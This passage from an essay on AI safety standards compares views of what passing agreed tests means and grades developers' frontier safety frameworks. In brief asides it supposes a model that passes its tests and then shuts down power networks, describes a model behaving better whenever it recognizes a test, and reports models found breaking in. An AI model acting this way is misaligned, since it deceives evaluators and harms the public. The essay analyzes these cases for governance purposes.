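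The threshold reduces in the same way. "A model that completes the attack counts as high-risk" and "add safeguards to high-risk models before release" combine into "if a model completes the attack, add safeguards before release," which no longer uses the term "high-risk." The term is still a convenient abbreviation. If any of three tests should trigger the same four safeguards, linking each test directly to each safeguard takes 3 × 4 = 12 rules, while linking each test and each safeguard to the label takes 3 + 4 = 7.

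Searle replied that a word like "property" carries rights and duties that a rule about grazing leaves out. Similarly, labeling a system "high-risk" might lead customers to expect a warning or insurers to ask for a higher premium. Hindriks and Guala can restate these expectations as further rules about conduct, and it isn't obvious that this would leave anything out. But this dispute matters less for safety than for social philosophy, because on both accounts a label doesn't change what a model can do.

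### A disaster within the rules

Suppose developers agree to release a model only if a shared set of tests indicates that its chance of causing a catastrophe in a year is at most 1 in 1,000. One developer's model passes every test, and the developer meets the standard's requirements for reporting and evaluator access. Six months later, the model shuts down power networks in several countries, causing deaths.

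| View | Was the model adequately safe? | Is the developer to blame? | Should the standard change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | Passing doesn't settle it; that depends on the real risk and what it would have cost to reduce it | Yes, if it should have known that a reasonable further precaution was available | Yes, if another standard would prevent more harm at a reasonable cost |
| **Constitutive** | Yes, by the rules in force at release | No, though the authors of the rules may be | People may adopt a new one, but the disaster can't show that the old one was wrong about safety |
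| **Mixed** | Only if the real risk was within the agreed limit | Usually not, unless it had reason to doubt the tests or the limit was plainly reckless | Change the tests if they missed a danger, and the limit if the accepted risk was too high |

The disaster is strong evidence that the tests missed something, though not proof, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 sometimes comes true. Suppose that beforehand, experts saw a 90 percent chance that the tests worked and the risk was 1 in 1,000, and a 10 percent chance that the tests had missed something and the risk was 1 in 20. The first possibility leads to a disaster with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. After a disaster, the chance that the tests had missed something is therefore 0.005 ÷ 0.0059, or about 85 percent. Every other developer that relied on those tests should stop relying on them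 immediately.

On a strict constitutive view, meeting the standard is what makes a system adequately safe. The view therefore can't make sense of the conclusion that the tests missed something about safety, which is a decisive objection to it as an account of risk.

The constitutive view is more persuasive about blame. A developer that paid for every agreed test and waited for the results has a fair complaint if a court later holds it to a new, stricter rule. If courts always did that, developers would also have less reason to follow the standard. Courts could largely protect developers who rely on the standard by treating compliance as strong evidence of care, but not as a complete defense.

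Whether meeting the standard excuses a developer also depends on what the developer knew. If its engineers had noticed that the model behaved better whenever it recognized a test, then passing the tests was poor evidence of safety, and the developer should have said so. If the developer had helped to write the standard and argued for weaker tests, it could be to blame for that even though it followed the rules.

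Florida's suit includes a claim of strict liability, which can require a company to pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for dangers their shared tests miss.

### Grading the frameworks

Having a safety framework is an easy standard to meet, and the 12 graded frameworks discussed earlier vary widely in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored Anthropic highest in December 2025, at 34 percent (one point below the top score cited earlier), and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

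The researchers weighted their 65 criteria and graded all 12 frameworks on each one. The 780 grades come with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling," the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice for each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
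| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The peer ceiling supports the kind of argument Hand made about radios. If one company has already committed to a practice, its rivals can't easily call that commitment impossible. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, for example, although it is routine in many other industries.

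Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. On the mixed view, this is a serious gap because setting the acceptable level of risk is one of a standard's main purposes.

The grades record whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and they involve subjective judgment. More fundamentally, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that assessing a framework "requires an ideal to measure against." Their ideal comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. A developer could object that the proposal draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accident records, while AI doesn't. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

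The choice of weights can change which company ranks first. Suppose company A scores 60 on governance and 10 on risk analysis, while company B scores 20 and 40. With equal weights, A leads by 35 to 30. If risk analysis counts for 70 percent of the total, B leads by 34 to 25.

So every score depends on a chosen standard, but some comparisons depend on that choice less than others. A framework that does worse than another on every criterion will rank lower however the criteria are weighted. Incident records might eventually show whether high-scoring companies are safer, though a company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents. Anthropic, which had the highest score, found three break-ins by its models by searching its records.
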